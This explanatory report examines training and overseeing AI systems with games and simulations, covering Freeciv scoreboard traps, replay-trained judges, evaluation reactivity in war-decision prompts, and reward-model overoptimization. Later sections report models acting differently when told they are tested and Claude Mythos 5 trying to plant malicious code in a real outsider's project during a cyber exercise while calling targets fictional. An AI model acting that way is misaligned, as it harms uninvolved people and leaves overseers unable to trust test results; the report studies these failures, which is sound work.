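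Larger tests also showed gains, including about ten percentage points on short programming tasks. But the starting model had not been trained to follow instructions, so some of the improvement may come from learning to present answers properly. Feng and colleagues repeated the training with a version that already followed instructions, and STRATAGEM beat SPIRAL on all five tests they report. That comparison doesn't include the model before training, so it can't show how much the games added.

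GPT-4's grades could also account for much of the improvement. Without the development term, the examination score fell from 20% to 13.3%. There is no comparison with a model that receives the same grades for its reasoning on ordinary problems, without games. The choice of game made surprisingly little difference on some tests. Training on noughts and crosses alone produced about the same programming results as training on all three games, which suggests that the model learned general habits of working through a problem more than anything specific to poker or negotiation.

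### Training in a simulated shop

A simulation can also resemble the intended work much more closely. *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) simulates an online shop for computer parts, with more than 2,500 linked records of customers, orders, products and so on. An AI system acts as a customer-support agent and uses 23 tools to search the records and make changes. In one task, it has to find every November order for a product, but each search returns at most ten results, so an agent that accepts the first ten will give the wrong answer.

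Experts wrote a checklist for each task, and an AI judge gave the agent credit for the share of items it satisfied. This partial credit lets an agent earn reward more often. In later work on similar environments, Surge AI, where Mehta and colleagues work, found that one model earned some reward on only 16.8% of tasks with all-or-nothing scoring, compared with 82.7% with partial credit.

Mehta and colleagues trained GLM 4.6, a large language model from China, on 1,000 of these tasks. Its success rate on 150 tasks kept out of training rose from 25.4% to 36.8%. It also improved on outside tests, by 7.4 percentage points in simulated retail customer service, 6.8 in long tasks with many software tools, and 4.5 in making several tool requests at once. The retail test belongs to the same family as Tau2, which Good Start Labs used.

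The largest of the three outside gains was on the test most like the training, which fits the evidence from staff selection in favour of job-specific simulations. Mehta and colleagues credit the realism and variety of their tasks, but they didn't train another copy of the model in a cruder shop, so they can't separate the effect of realism from that of practice with tools. Surge AI also has an interest in the answer, because it develops such training environments.

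| | Good Start Labs | Feng and colleagues | Mehta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Diplomacy, always as France | Three short text games | Tasks in a simulated shop |
| Source of reward | Supply centres and messages | Winning, adjusted by GPT-4's grades | Expert checklists, scored by an AI judge |
| Reported transfer | Customer service and industrial tasks, no published scores | 10 points on two mathematics competitions | 4.5 to 7.4 points on three tests of tool use |
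| Useful missing control | Equal training on a dull task with the same tools | The same grades without games | A less realistic shop |

### Tests that finish too soon

These studies give reason to think that training in a game or simulation can improve a language model elsewhere, but none of them measures judgment over years. Mathematics problems have known answers, and a customer-service test ends when the agent has handled the request, so that test doesn't show whether a generous refund policy would keep customers or bankrupt the shop. The skills that transferred may also help with long-horizon decisions, since careful reasoning and correct use of records are useful to any adviser, but they don't include knowing which risks are worth taking.

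A more relevant test would compare a model trained on full games of Diplomacy with an otherwise identical model trained on something else. Given the same real negotiations, each would predict which agreements would still be in force two years later and recommend changes to make them last. The predictions could be scored after two years, but the recommendations would be harder to score because most would never be tried.

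## A Civilization-style game replayed to see which positions were better

In a computer game, researchers can try every recommendation by going back to a saved position. Liu, Che and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn* to test whether a game's own score is a good guide to long-horizon decisions. The position with the higher score often led to the worse result, so they trained a judge on replays to supply a better signal.

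### Freeciv and its score

Freeciv is a free game modelled on *Civilization*. Each player starts with a few settlers, then founds cities, researches technologies, builds armies and wonders (unique buildings such as the Pyramids), and negotiates with or fights the neighbours. Liu and colleagues had a language model play one of four countries for up to 120 turns. Bots, the computer players built into the game, ran the other three.

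Freeciv shows a running score for every player. In the source code of an older version, from the Freeciv Project (2003), the formula is:

score = citizens + 2 × technologies + 5 × wonders + units built/10 + units killed/3 + culture/50

A spaceship that reaches its destination earns extra points.

Because the score counts only what a country already has, it can fall when a player invests. Under the rules in the main experiments, creating a group of settlers takes two citizens from their home city, which lowers the score by two points. The new city may add far more than that to the score, but only after many turns.

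Suppose, using invented figures, that on turn 40 Country A has 16 citizens, seven technologies and a wonder, for a score of 35. Country B also has seven technologies, but no wonder and only 12 citizens, because four have left as settlers, so its score is 26. By turn 120, A has 60 points and B, with its extra cities, has 90. A system rewarded for its current score would learn to play like A.

Such a pair of positions is a scoreboard trap. In symbols, positions s₁ and s₂ form a trap when:

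score(s₁) > score(s₂) and Y(s₁) < Y(s₂)

Y(s) is the average final score over several playthroughs from position s. In the example, 35 is greater than 26, but 60 is less than 90.

### How often the score misleads

Liu and colleagues looked for traps in eight games, using whatever number each game displays or players commonly count.

| Game | Number used as the score | Pairs that are traps |
|---|---|---|
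| Backgammon | Lead in distance left to travel | 8% |
| Catan | Public victory points | 14% |
| Chess | Value of the pieces | 16% |
| Hearts | Penalty points so far | 18% |
| Freeciv | Running score | 26% |
| 2048 | Running score | 31% |
| Go on a small board | Area held | 39% |
| Othello | Lead in discs | 68% |

In Othello, the player with fewer discs usually had the better prospects, so a system trained on the disc count would do better with the sign reversed. In Freeciv, traps made up 55% of pairs from the opening tenth of a game but only 8% of pairs from the final tenth, when little time remains to benefit from an investment.

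These rates apply to the players and pairs tested. Most of the games were between deliberately weak programs, and the Hearts players moved at random. Stronger chess players might convert an extra piece into a win more reliably, which would lower the rate. The researchers also left out pairs whose expected results were too close to tell apart.

The pairs in the table come from different games, so the positions also differ in their maps and neighbours, which a player can't choose. Comparing games that began from the same saved position is closer to a real choice between strategies. When Liu and colleagues compared such games at the same turn, 18% to 23% of pairs were traps up to turn 69, and 7% to 10% after that.

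A smaller experiment suggests that the score becomes less useful as games get longer. Its correlation with the final result was 0.81 in 60-turn games, 0.53 in 70-turn games and 0.12 in 80-turn games, while the share of traps rose from 30% to 54%. But there were only ten games of each length, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.37 to 0.95 for the 60-turn correlation and from about −0.55 to 0.70 for the 80-turn correlation. The researchers averaged over several turns, but this adds little information because the turns come from the same ten games.

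The 80-turn games may have been hard to predict. Even the average of eight replays had a correlation of only 0.58 with their final scores, compared with 0.98 for the 60-turn games. The 26% in the table comes from 40 games of 120 turns, so traps did not keep becoming more common as games got longer. The study is strong evidence that the score often misleads, but weak evidence that it misleads steadily more as games get longer.

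### From replays to a judge

Bots play a saved position to the end eight times with different random numbers, and the average of the eight final scores is the position's value, Y(s). The same saved game, random numbers and moves always produce the same result, and there is no referee who can overturn it.

Averaging removes much of the luck. If single results from a position have a standard deviation of 10 points, the average of eight has a standard error of 10/√8, or about 3.5. Liu and colleagues kept a pair only if the two averages differed by more than twice their combined standard error. With an error of 3.5 on each side, the difference would have to exceed:

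2 × √(3.5² + 3.5²) ≈ 10 points

They added positions from the language model's own games. Each of these positions had been played out only once, so its value was that game's final score.

The researchers then trained the judge, the small language model Qwen2.5-7B, on 10,800 pairs of positions. For each position, it reads every player's score and a description of one country's gold, technologies, cities and units. It predicts which position will lead to the higher final score. During testing, the researchers showed it each pair in both orders, because a model's answer can depend on which position comes first.

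### From preferences to a reward

A preference between two positions is not yet a reward, because training needs a number for the one position the player has reached. The judge therefore compares that position with four reference positions whose final scores are known. For each reference r, it estimates the probability that the new position s will end better:

w = average of P(s beats r) over the four references

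Φ(s) = the reference score at quantile w

Φ (phi) is the estimated final score. A quantile of 0 is the lowest reference score, 1 is the highest, and quantiles in between are interpolated linearly between neighbouring scores.

Suppose the references ended with 10, 20, 30 and 40 points, and the judge gives the new position probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 of beating them. The average is 0.6. There are three gaps between the four scores, so:

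Φ = 10 + 0.6 × 3 × 10 = 28

The player now sends out settlers, and the current score falls by two. The judge raises the probabilities for the new position to 0.95, 0.85, 0.7 and 0.3, which average 0.7. Φ becomes 31, so the decision receives a reward of 3 even though the current score fell.

Rewarding changes in Φ stops a player from collecting points by repeatedly spoiling and repairing a position, since the losses and gains add up to zero. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proved that adding a reward of this form never changes which strategy is best. It also showed that no other form of added reward guarantees this without further assumptions about the task.

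To credit a decision, Liu and colleagues add up the later changes, giving each step 0.9 times the weight of the one before:

credit = (Φ₁ − Φ₀) + 0.9(Φ₂ − Φ₁) + … + 0.9ⁿ(R − Φₙ)

Φ₀ is the estimate before the decision, n is the number of steps left, and R is the actual final score. If the estimate goes from 28 to 31 and then to 30, and the game ends with a score of 34, the credit is:

3 + 0.9 × (−1) + 0.81 × 4 = 5.34

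The last term corrects the judge against the real result, but its weight shrinks quickly for earlier decisions. Fifty steps before the end, the weight is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, so credit for early decisions depends almost entirely on the judge. With a factor of 1 instead of 0.9, the intermediate terms would cancel, leaving R − Φ₀, and the judge's mistakes could not change which strategy was best. But training would again depend on one noisy result at the end.

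The choice of references also matters. The researchers replaced them as the player improved, because a player that easily beats all four references gets no further guidance. In one run, switching from references that ended with 7 to 33 points to a set that ended with 2 to 36 turned a slight decline during training into a slight improvement.

### What the judge learned

The researchers tested the judge and six untrained models, including five from OpenAI, on pairs from games kept out of training. The untrained models got 26% to 34% of the traps right. Warning the OpenAI models in the prompt that visible scores can mislead raised their accuracy only to between 32% and 38%.

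Some results fall below 50% because the test set consists entirely of traps, which are pairs that the current score gets wrong by definition. Any judge that relies on the current score will therefore do worse than a coin toss on this set. The last column of the table estimates accuracy on an ordinary mixture in which 26% of pairs are traps.

| Judge | Traps | Other pairs | Ordinary mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
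| Current score | 0% | 100% | 74% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 26% | 77% | 63% |
| GPT-6 Astra, the best untrained model on traps | 34% | 82% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 3,592 pairs labelled by GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 76% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, the same pairs labelled by replays | 61% | 86% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 10,800 pairs labelled mostly or partly by replays | 77.5% | 88% | 85% |

On the ordinary mixture, the untrained models would do worse than someone who just read the scoreboard. The full judge would do better, because it improved greatly on traps without losing much elsewhere. It also used more than the score, since it got 69% of the traps right with every score hidden and 11% with only the scores visible.

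The two judges trained on 3,592 pairs differed only in where their labels came from, so they are the fairest test of which source is better. The judge trained on GPT-5.6 Sol's opinions stayed below 50% on traps, close to GPT-5.6 Sol's own 33%. A stronger model's opinions were therefore not a substitute for labels based on what happened in the replayed games.

A language model's opinions have worked better as feedback in NetHack, a game about exploring a dungeon. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, had Llama 2 compare short messages from the game and trained a reward model on its preferences. A player rewarded only by that model achieved a higher game score than one trained on the score itself. The player trained on the score rushed down to levels with dangerous monsters and died sooner. Common sense is probably enough to judge that killing a monster is better than starving,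 but not to forecast which of two countries will be larger in 80 turns.

The judge did much worse under an unfamiliar set of Freeciv rules, where it got 59% of traps right. GPT-6 Astra got 49% on a smaller sample of them, but the difference could be chance. The judge may have done worse partly because the test used positions from the first 65 turns, when prediction is harder. Still, its advantage over a coin toss shrank by about two-thirds when the rules changed within a single game. That is a discouraging sign for transfer to decisions outside games, which the researchers did not test.

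### What the player learned

The player was another small language model, Qwen3-8B. It learned the end of the game first, starting from saved positions with 20 turns left, then 40, then 80, before playing all 120 turns. Each phase had 12 rounds of 64 games. The table shows how many points the player gained in each phase under different rewards, averaged over three training runs, and its final score in full games.

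| Reward | Last 20 turns | Last 40 | Last 80 | Full game | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-of-game score | 0.53 | 7.11 | 5.04 | 2.87 | 23.21 |
| Current score | 2.72 | 3.68 | 0.83 | 4.87 | 23.29 |
| Judge | 0.62 | 3.61 | 8.94 | 2.77 | 21.30 |
| Current score, then judge | | | | 5.21 | 22.37 |
| End-of-game score, then judge | | | | 5.15 | 23.35 |

With 80 turns left, the judge produced a gain of 8.94 points, 77% more than the 5.04 points from the end-of-game score. This is the study's best evidence that replay-based rewards help with delayed consequences. The judge did better in all three runs, but its advantage ranged from 0.7 to 6.9 points. With so few runs and so much variation, the 95% confidence interval for that advantage is about −4 to 12 points.

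The players also started from different levels, because each continued from its own previous phase. The judge had helped less than the end-of-game score in the 40-turn phase, which left more room for improvement. If the study lists its runs in the same order throughout, the run with the largest gain, 11.6 points, ended the 80-turn phase at 52.4, the lowest result of any player trained on a single reward. It began the phase at about 41, no better than the untrained model, so much of its gain was catching up with the other players.

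In full games, the player trained with the judge alone was the weakest of the trained players. Rivals eliminated it in 9.7% of games, compared with 3.5% for the player trained on the current score. Liu and colleagues therefore tried combinations that used a simpler reward early in each game and shifted to the judge around turn 35. The best player trained this way scored 23.35, only 0.06 points above the player trained on the current score. Training of any kind mattered far more than the choice of reward, since the untrained model scored 7.38 and the best method based on prompting alone scored 13.23.

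The combinations were needed because the judge evaluates openings poorly. In turns 10 to 29 of full games, its estimates had a rank correlation of about 0.1 with the final result, compared with about 0.35 for the current score. The estimates improved later but never predicted the result better than the score did. They could still be useful in the middle of the game because they contained information that the score lacked.

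This player also seems to lose most of its points in the opening. Players that started from saved positions on turn 40 finished with 52 to 60 points, while those that started from turn 1 finished with about 23. The saved positions probably came from games played by bots, which would mean that the bots play the first 40 turns much better than the trained model does. The judge therefore helped least with the decisions whose effects had the longest to play out.

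### Bots as the players of the future

A replay measures how well the bots playing it do from a position. If a country has saved gold for a purchase that the bots never make, the replays will understate the gold's value. The bots also play the opponents, so an undefended border may look safe only because they rarely attack it.

*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) studied the same problem in mathematics, where a program can estimate how good a step in a solution is by having a model finish the solution from there many times. It found that very strong and very weak models are both poor choices for this, because a very strong model succeeds after good and bad steps alike, and a very weak one fails after both.

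Suppose a single attempt succeeds 20% of the time after a good step and 10% of the time after a bad one. A solver that gets four attempts succeeds 59% of the time after the good step and 34% after the bad one, so the gap widens from 10 percentage points to 25. With 50 attempts, it succeeds almost always after either step, and the gap shrinks to half a percentage point. A solver weaker than the model in training can still be useful if it succeeds more often after good steps than after bad ones.

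Bots of moderate skill may therefore be a reasonable choice for Freeciv, and including the language model's own games made the labels depend less on the bots. For advice to a government, the players who continue the game would need to behave like the officials who would carry out the decision and the rivals who would respond to it. Behavioural fidelity would then be a problem again, even though the labels are outcome data.

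### A later score as the goal

In the replays, the goal is the score on turn 120. This gives the player a longer horizon, but still a finite one. Founding a city on turn 118 still uses up citizens that the city can't replace by turn 120, although a real country would benefit from a new city for centuries. A position that looks good on turn 120 could itself be a trap if the game continued to turn 200.

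People exploit final scores too. According to a comment in the Freeciv Project's code, the developers removed citizens' happiness from the score formula because players could manipulate it too easily at the end of the game.

In *Civilization V*, a player can win by conquest, science, culture or diplomacy. *CivBench* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found that the game's score predicted conquest reasonably well, but players who won in other ways often did not lead on score. The researchers trained models on positions from recorded games to estimate each player's chance of winning. When they compared a random position of an eventual winner with a random position of a loser, the models gave the winner's position the higher estimate 86.5% of the time, compared with 82.5% for the score. The researchers still warn against treating success in the game as evidence of competence outside it.

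Freeciv has a definite final score, but a government deciding on a trade agreement would first have to choose how to weigh incomes, jobs and relations with its neighbours. It could not determine those weights by replaying the decision.

### Decisions without a saved position

Some real work can also be saved and resumed from an earlier point. *SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains programming systems by saving the whole file system and the model's record of its work after every turn. When an attempt fails, the system can return to an earlier point and continue differently. On three programming benchmarks, this beat a standard training method by an average of 13.9 points. *SERO* (Rong, Shi and colleagues, 2026) similarly restores saved states in simulated household and shopping tasks.

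The method suits programming because everything that matters is on the disk. The researchers forbid programs from running in the background so that the saved copy includes everything important. A trade agreement, by contrast, changes factories, voters and foreign governments, which nobody can restore to an earlier state.

When developers have no saved position to replay, they can simulate what might follow. In *RLHS* (2025), people see simulated consequences of an AI system's advice before they rate it. In three consultancy tasks, systems trained this way were more useful to people than systems trained on immediate reactions. The paper acknowledges that a simple simulation may not capture multi-stage causes and effects, which are common in long-horizon decisions.

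A program that adjudicates a wargame could save the map, the forces and the messages, but the human players would remember how the first attempt went. New teams could instead take over from the saved position after reading what the previous teams had promised and threatened. With eight teams per position, the 115 teams in the cyber crisis game would be enough to evaluate 14 positions.

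## War decisions by models that are told they are being tested

An overseer needs to know whether an AI system's moves in a game were good and whether it would choose the same way outside the game. Replaying the game can show only whether the moves were good. Signs of a test can change how a system behaves, an effect called evaluation reactivity. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) measured how much one such sign changed language models' judgments of a possible war.

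### One added sentence

In September 2026 Maxim Chupilkin, a political scientist at the University of Oxford, tested 20 models from 13 developers, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Each model played a national leader deciding whether to launch a full-scale war to make another government change its policy. The prompt gave five forecasts, each low or high: the probability of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost. The model then rated its willingness to order the war from 0 to 100.

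Five forecasts with two levels each make 2⁵, or 32, scenarios. Every model judged each scenario ten times as written and ten times with one sentence added at the start: "You are tested for alignment with human values." That makes:

20 models × 32 scenarios × 10 repetitions × 2 versions = 12,800 judgments

The added sentence reduced average willingness to start the war from 20.72 to 7.29, and the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is about 11 to 16 points. The average fell for all 20 models, by between 5 and 27 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the largest fall, from 26.83 to 0.06.

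The sentence also changed which forecasts mattered most. Scores bunched near zero when it was present, so every forecast moved them by fewer points. To compare the forecasts' relative importance, Chupilkin measured each effect in standard deviations of the model's own scores. The table shows the difference in willingness between a high and a low forecast in these units.

| Forecast | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
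|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | +1.14 | +0.79 |
| Domestic support | +0.60 | +0.30 |
| Civilian victims | −0.81 | −0.88 |
| Military victims | −0.33 | −0.12 |
| Economic cost | −0.29 | −0.08 |

Without the sentence telling models they were being tested, the probability of success had the largest effect on the decisions of 17 models, and civilian victims had the largest effect on those of the other three. With it, nine of the 17 switched to civilian victims and none of the three switched to success, so civilian victims had the largest effect for 12 models and success for eight.

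The sentence moved civilian victims into first place mostly by lowering the models' weight on success. The average weight on civilian victims hardly changed, and for eight models it fell.

The forecasts also became a poorer guide to the scores. In a balanced experiment like this one, each forecast accounts for a quarter of its squared effect, so one common set of weights explains this share of the variation without the sentence:

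(1.14² + 0.60² + 0.81² + 0.33² + 0.29²) / 4 ≈ 0.63

With the sentence, the share is only 0.38. Differences between models, special combinations of forecasts and random variation account for the rest.

### Two wars and two rankings

Suppose a government is considering two wars. War A will probably succeed but kill many civilians, while War B will probably fail but kill few. The other forecasts are the same for both. Using the weights in the table, the average model's preference for War A over War B is:

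without the sentence: 1.14 − 0.81 = 0.33

with the sentence: 0.79 − 0.88 = −0.09

The model ranks War A higher without the sentence and War B very slightly higher with it. The difference with the sentence is so close to zero that the average ranking could be a tie, but the individual weights for the nine models that switched imply the same reversal.

Because the test sentence changed the weights, no single correction recovers the original answers in every scenario. If it had only lowered every score by 13 points, War A would still have come first, and an overseer who knew about the reduction could have added the points back. An overseer who saw only the answers given under the test sentence would conclude that civilian deaths mattered most to the system, and might trust it to advise against a bloody war that looked winnable. For nine models, that conclusion would be least reliable for that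 kind of war.

A change in level still matters to an overseer who approves any system that scores below a fixed limit. With a limit of 10, for example, the average model would fail without the sentence and pass with it.

### What the sentence may have done

The sentence is unusually blunt and mentions human values, so a model trained to be helpful could read it as a request to prioritize them. Chupilkin did not try other wordings, so the experiment can't separate the effect of being tested from the effect of the words "human values". He also stresses that the results do not show that any model intended to deceive.

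In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026) came closer to separating these effects. They gave four models 199 harmful requests in English and five Indian languages, and varied the note that preceded the requests. Telling the models that the company logged responses to improve its product raised the refusal rate by 2.5 percentage points. Telling them that an AI safety team reviewed the logs raised it by 7.1 points, and announcing a formal safety evaluation raised it by 13.8 points. Logging alone therefore had little effect, and the models seem to have reacted more to hints about what the reviewers were looking for. However, these were fairly small models with their reasoning mode switched off.

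Calling something a game can have the opposite effect. Touchent found that several models refused to answer a direct question about launching a nuclear strike, but all nine in the study took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game. A wargame used for oversight is both a game and a test, so its description could have either effect on a model.

Chupilkin's scenarios are also highly simplified. A "high" number of civilian victims could mean a thousand or a million, and nothing happens after the model gives its rating. A list of five forecasts followed by a request for a number looks like a test even without the sentence saying that it is one. The experiment therefore compares an announced test with an unannounced one, and the difference between them may be larger or smaller than the difference between a test and real use.

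### A target described as real

In July 2026 Claude Mythos 5, a model from Anthropic, acted outside its simulation during a cybersecurity exercise for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The model had internet access, and its usual cyber safeguards were off. It was supposed to break into a simulated network, but instead it tried to slip malicious code into a real software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine runs out of 43 the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the attempted attack caused no real-world harm.

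Mythos 5 had called the people it was attacking "personas", so it may have attacked because it thought they were characters in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation for the institute in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They went back to the point just before the attack and added up to 16 statements to the model's summary of its earlier work. These statements indicated that the maintainer was a real outsider or that the internet connection was real. They then let the model continue.

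The added statements did not reduce the rate of attack. Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs that included all 16 statements. When the researchers stopped and asked the model about the maintainer, it answered more than half the time that an attack would harm a real person once it had seen about four statements. A section telling the model not to attack worked much better than the statements, but the model still attacked in three of 25 runs.

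Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The size of this gap between their answers and their actions depends on the question, and when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models.

Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for treating the maintainer as fictional. In 12% of its answers to that question, it cited the year 2026 as a sign that the environment was artificial, although Anthropic released the model in June 2026. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which favoured the conclusion that let the model carry on. They suspect that training rewarded models for finishing tasks, but they lacked the details of Anthropic's training needed to confirm this.

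The replays were also simulations, which is an important weakness. A program without internet access generated a fictional result for each action, so nobody was at risk, whatever was written in the notes. A model that detected this could have been right to ignore the notes. But the July attack took place on the real internet, so the simulation can't be the whole explanation.

### Good and bad conduct as evidence

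The two studies changed different things. Chupilkin's sentence described the purpose of the test, while the edited notes described the target. Chupilkin asked for a single rating, whereas Mythos 5 was well into a long task and had already prepared its attack. Chupilkin's 20 models did not include Mythos 5, but both studies included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

The results are compatible. A few words easily changed models' answers, including Mythos 5's answers about the maintainer, but Mythos 5's actions did not follow its answers. Chupilkin's ratings are also answers, so a model that rates a war at 7 out of 100 might still escalate when managing a crisis over many turns, as several models did in simulated nuclear crises.

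Together, the studies suggest that good conduct in a recognisable test should reassure an overseer less than bad conduct should worry them. Suppose that half of all systems are dangerous. In a test that the systems recognise, safe ones behave well 98% of the time and dangerous ones 80% of the time. These figures are invented. The probability that a system is dangerous is then:

after good conduct: 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.98) ≈ 0.45

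after bad conduct: 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.02) ≈ 0.91

Good conduct barely lowers the initial 50%, while bad conduct raises it a lot. Järviniemi and colleagues similarly advise evaluators to take harmful behaviour seriously even when the model has written that it is in a simulation.

That advice applies less well to wargames. Attacking an outsider broke the limits of the cybersecurity exercise, whether or not the outsider was real, but a nuclear strike in a strategy game may be a legal move that the rules reward. If safe systems also launched strikes in 15% of such games because they were playing to win, the probability that a system was unsafe, given that it launched a strike, would be only 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.15), or about 0.57.

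Progress is also hard to measure if models act differently when they suspect a test. In a separate set of 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, its successor Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, and Claude Opus 5.5 in none. Anthropic may have made the newer models safer, but those models also suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in only 2% of runs. The researchers could not separate these two explanations for the drop.

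Models that suspect a test don't always act cautiously. GPT-6 Astra attempted the attack in 32% of runs, although in 89% it wrote that the results of its actions were fabricated. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) reports that the model often described the same target as both real and simulated at different points in a run. In robot-control tests, *SayDo* (2026) found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous episodes where its reasoning showed suspicion of a test, compared with 39% of other hazardous episodes. Yet in one episode a model wrote that refusing might be the "correct" response to a simulated test, then carried out the hazardous instruction.

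### Simulations built from real conversations

Some simulations do predict how a model will behave in use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method using recent ChatGPT conversations, stripped of identifying details. A new model writes a reply to replace the old model's last one, and an automated grader counts instances of 20 kinds of undesirable behaviour. OpenAI repeats the count in real conversations after release.

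The predicted rates were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a real rate of 10 in 100,000 might be predicted as 15 or about 7. GPT-5.2 classed only 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, close to the 5.4% for real conversations and far below the nearly 100% for traditional tests.

Some errors were much larger. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that one behaviour of GPT-5.4 was 21 times as common as predicted. Across all 20 behaviours, the forecasts were no better on average than assuming that rates would stay the same as in the previous model. They beat that assumption for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed substantially.

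The method needs many real situations and a later count to check against, and decisions to start a war provide neither. It also examines one reply at a time and can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, so it would miss a rare but disastrous recommendation.

### People also know that a game is a game

Low stakes may make human players bolder than they would be in office, whereas Chupilkin's test sentence made models more cautious. Applying a correction designed for human players to models could therefore make the error worse. People may also become more cautious when tested, since an official told that observers are grading respect for human life would probably choose more carefully. Chupilkin tested no people, so his experiment can't show which group reacts more.

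People have better ways than language models to tell a game from reality. A minister can recognise a real crisis from the building, the staff and the telephone calls, while a model usually receives both games and real tasks as text. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four further cases in which Claude models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, although a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. The models tended to disregard or misread evidence that the connection was real.

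Reactivity is easier to measure in models than in people, because a researcher can give a model the same scenario with and without a sentence saying it is a test, starting fresh each time. But this comparison measures only the model's reaction to the signs of a test that the researcher thought to vary.

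## What it would take to use play as reward or oversight data

Suppose a developer plans to train an AI to advise a government in confrontations with other states, using crisis simulations played by experts. The developer has to turn a limited amount of play into thousands of scores, and a mistake at any stage of that process can affect the AI's advice.

### From recruited experts to a deployed adviser

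In one game, a hostile neighbour blockades an ally's port. A team of five former officials sends cargo ships with a naval escort, while another team in the same crisis imposes sanctions and waits. Referees decide the immediate results. The developer saves both positions, and new teams play on from each for another year of game time. If the games that continue from the sanctions tend to end better, by a measure agreed in advance, the developer labels sanctions the better choice.

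A judge learns from many such pairs. Its scores then serve as the reward for the adviser, a language model that writes recommendations for new crises. Officials begin to consult the adviser after it has been tested.

| Step | What to record | What can go wrong | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruit players | Rank, experience, employer | Players are bolder than serving officials | Have some serving officials play the same crises |
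| Write the crisis | Every draft and who changed it | The text favours the sponsor's preferred option | Ask outsiders to guess that option from the text |
| Play | Messages, rejected options, orders, reasons | Players attack because the game is about to end | Compare games with known and hidden end dates |
| Adjudicate | Original result, any change, who ordered it | Referees protect one side | Have a second referee rule without knowing the sponsor's side |
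| Continue saved positions | Each team's moves and final result | Weak play makes a good position look bad | Repeat some with stronger and weaker teams |
| Train the judge | Each pair, its label and its source game | The judge learns the players' style of writing | Test it on whole crises kept out of training |
| Train the adviser | Samples of advice at regular intervals | Only the judge's scores improve | Have experts grade samples without seeing the scores |
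| Deploy | Advice, the official's decision, later results | The adviser behaves differently than in tests | Compare its real advice with its test advice |

A cheaper version would skip the continued games and train the judge on the experts' choices alone, mistakes included.

### How many games, and at what price

If half of all expert teams would choose the escort, the 95% margin of error for an estimate from 21 teams, the number in the first comparison of experts and language models, is:

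1.96 × √(0.25/21) ≈ 0.21

The true share could be anywhere from about 29% to 71%. With 425 games, as in SIGNAL, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points. Halving that margin takes four times as many games, and each estimate covers only one choice in one version of one crisis.

A judge needs many comparisons, drawn from many crises. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that judges of any size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. The Freeciv judge learned from 10,800 pairs. If 115 teams each write one plan for the same crisis, their plans can be paired in 115 × 114 / 2 = 6,555 ways, but those pairs contain only 115 different plans and cover only one crisis.

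*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) gives a more recent indication of how many expert assessments might be needed. Of the set-ups that succeeded, those using the fewest assessments took about 3,000 at the start and another 1,500 each time the judge was updated, or 7,500 in total with three updates. Those were assessments of a model's writing, so the number needed for crisis decisions could be quite different.

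The cost estimates here rest on assumed prices. If an expert costs $1,000 a day and a team of five makes four decisions a day, each decision costs $1,250, and the total is:

7,500 × $1,250 ≈ $9.4 million

A large AI company could afford this, but it would also need 9,375 days of experts' time. The cyber crisis game's 580 players would have supplied about a sixteenth of that if each had given one day.

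Finding out which decisions were better costs far more. If eight teams each spend a day playing on from each position, labelling one pair of positions takes 16 team-days, or $80,000, and labelling 2,000 separate pairs would cost $160 million. Using each position in several pairs would cost less, but each pair would add less information. AI players could continue the games cheaply, as bots did in Freeciv, but the reliability of the labels would then depend on whether those players act like officials.

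Having experts assess written recommendations is much cheaper than playing. An expert who spends half an hour on each could assess 16 in an eight-hour day, so 7,500 assessments would cost about $470,000. However, these would be opinions about the advice, with no result from play to support them.

### Training hard against an imperfect judge

Gao and colleagues measured what happens when a language model is optimized too far against a reward model. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of human raters and treated its scores as the truth. They then trained smaller reward models on its preferences. As the language model's score from a small reward model increased, its score from the large one rose at first and then fell.

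The simplest case involves no further training. The model writes n answers, and the judge picks the one it likes best. Gao and colleagues found that true quality, measured from the model's starting level, follows this curve:

quality = d × (α − β × d), where d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Here d measures how far the selection has moved from the model's usual answers, and α and β depend on the judge. If α is 0.6 and β is 0.2, quality peaks when d is 1.5, which corresponds to choosing from about 25 answers. When d reaches 3, at about 22,000 answers, the answer the judge rates highest is no better than one picked at random. With reinforcement learning, quality follows a different formula but also rises and then falls.

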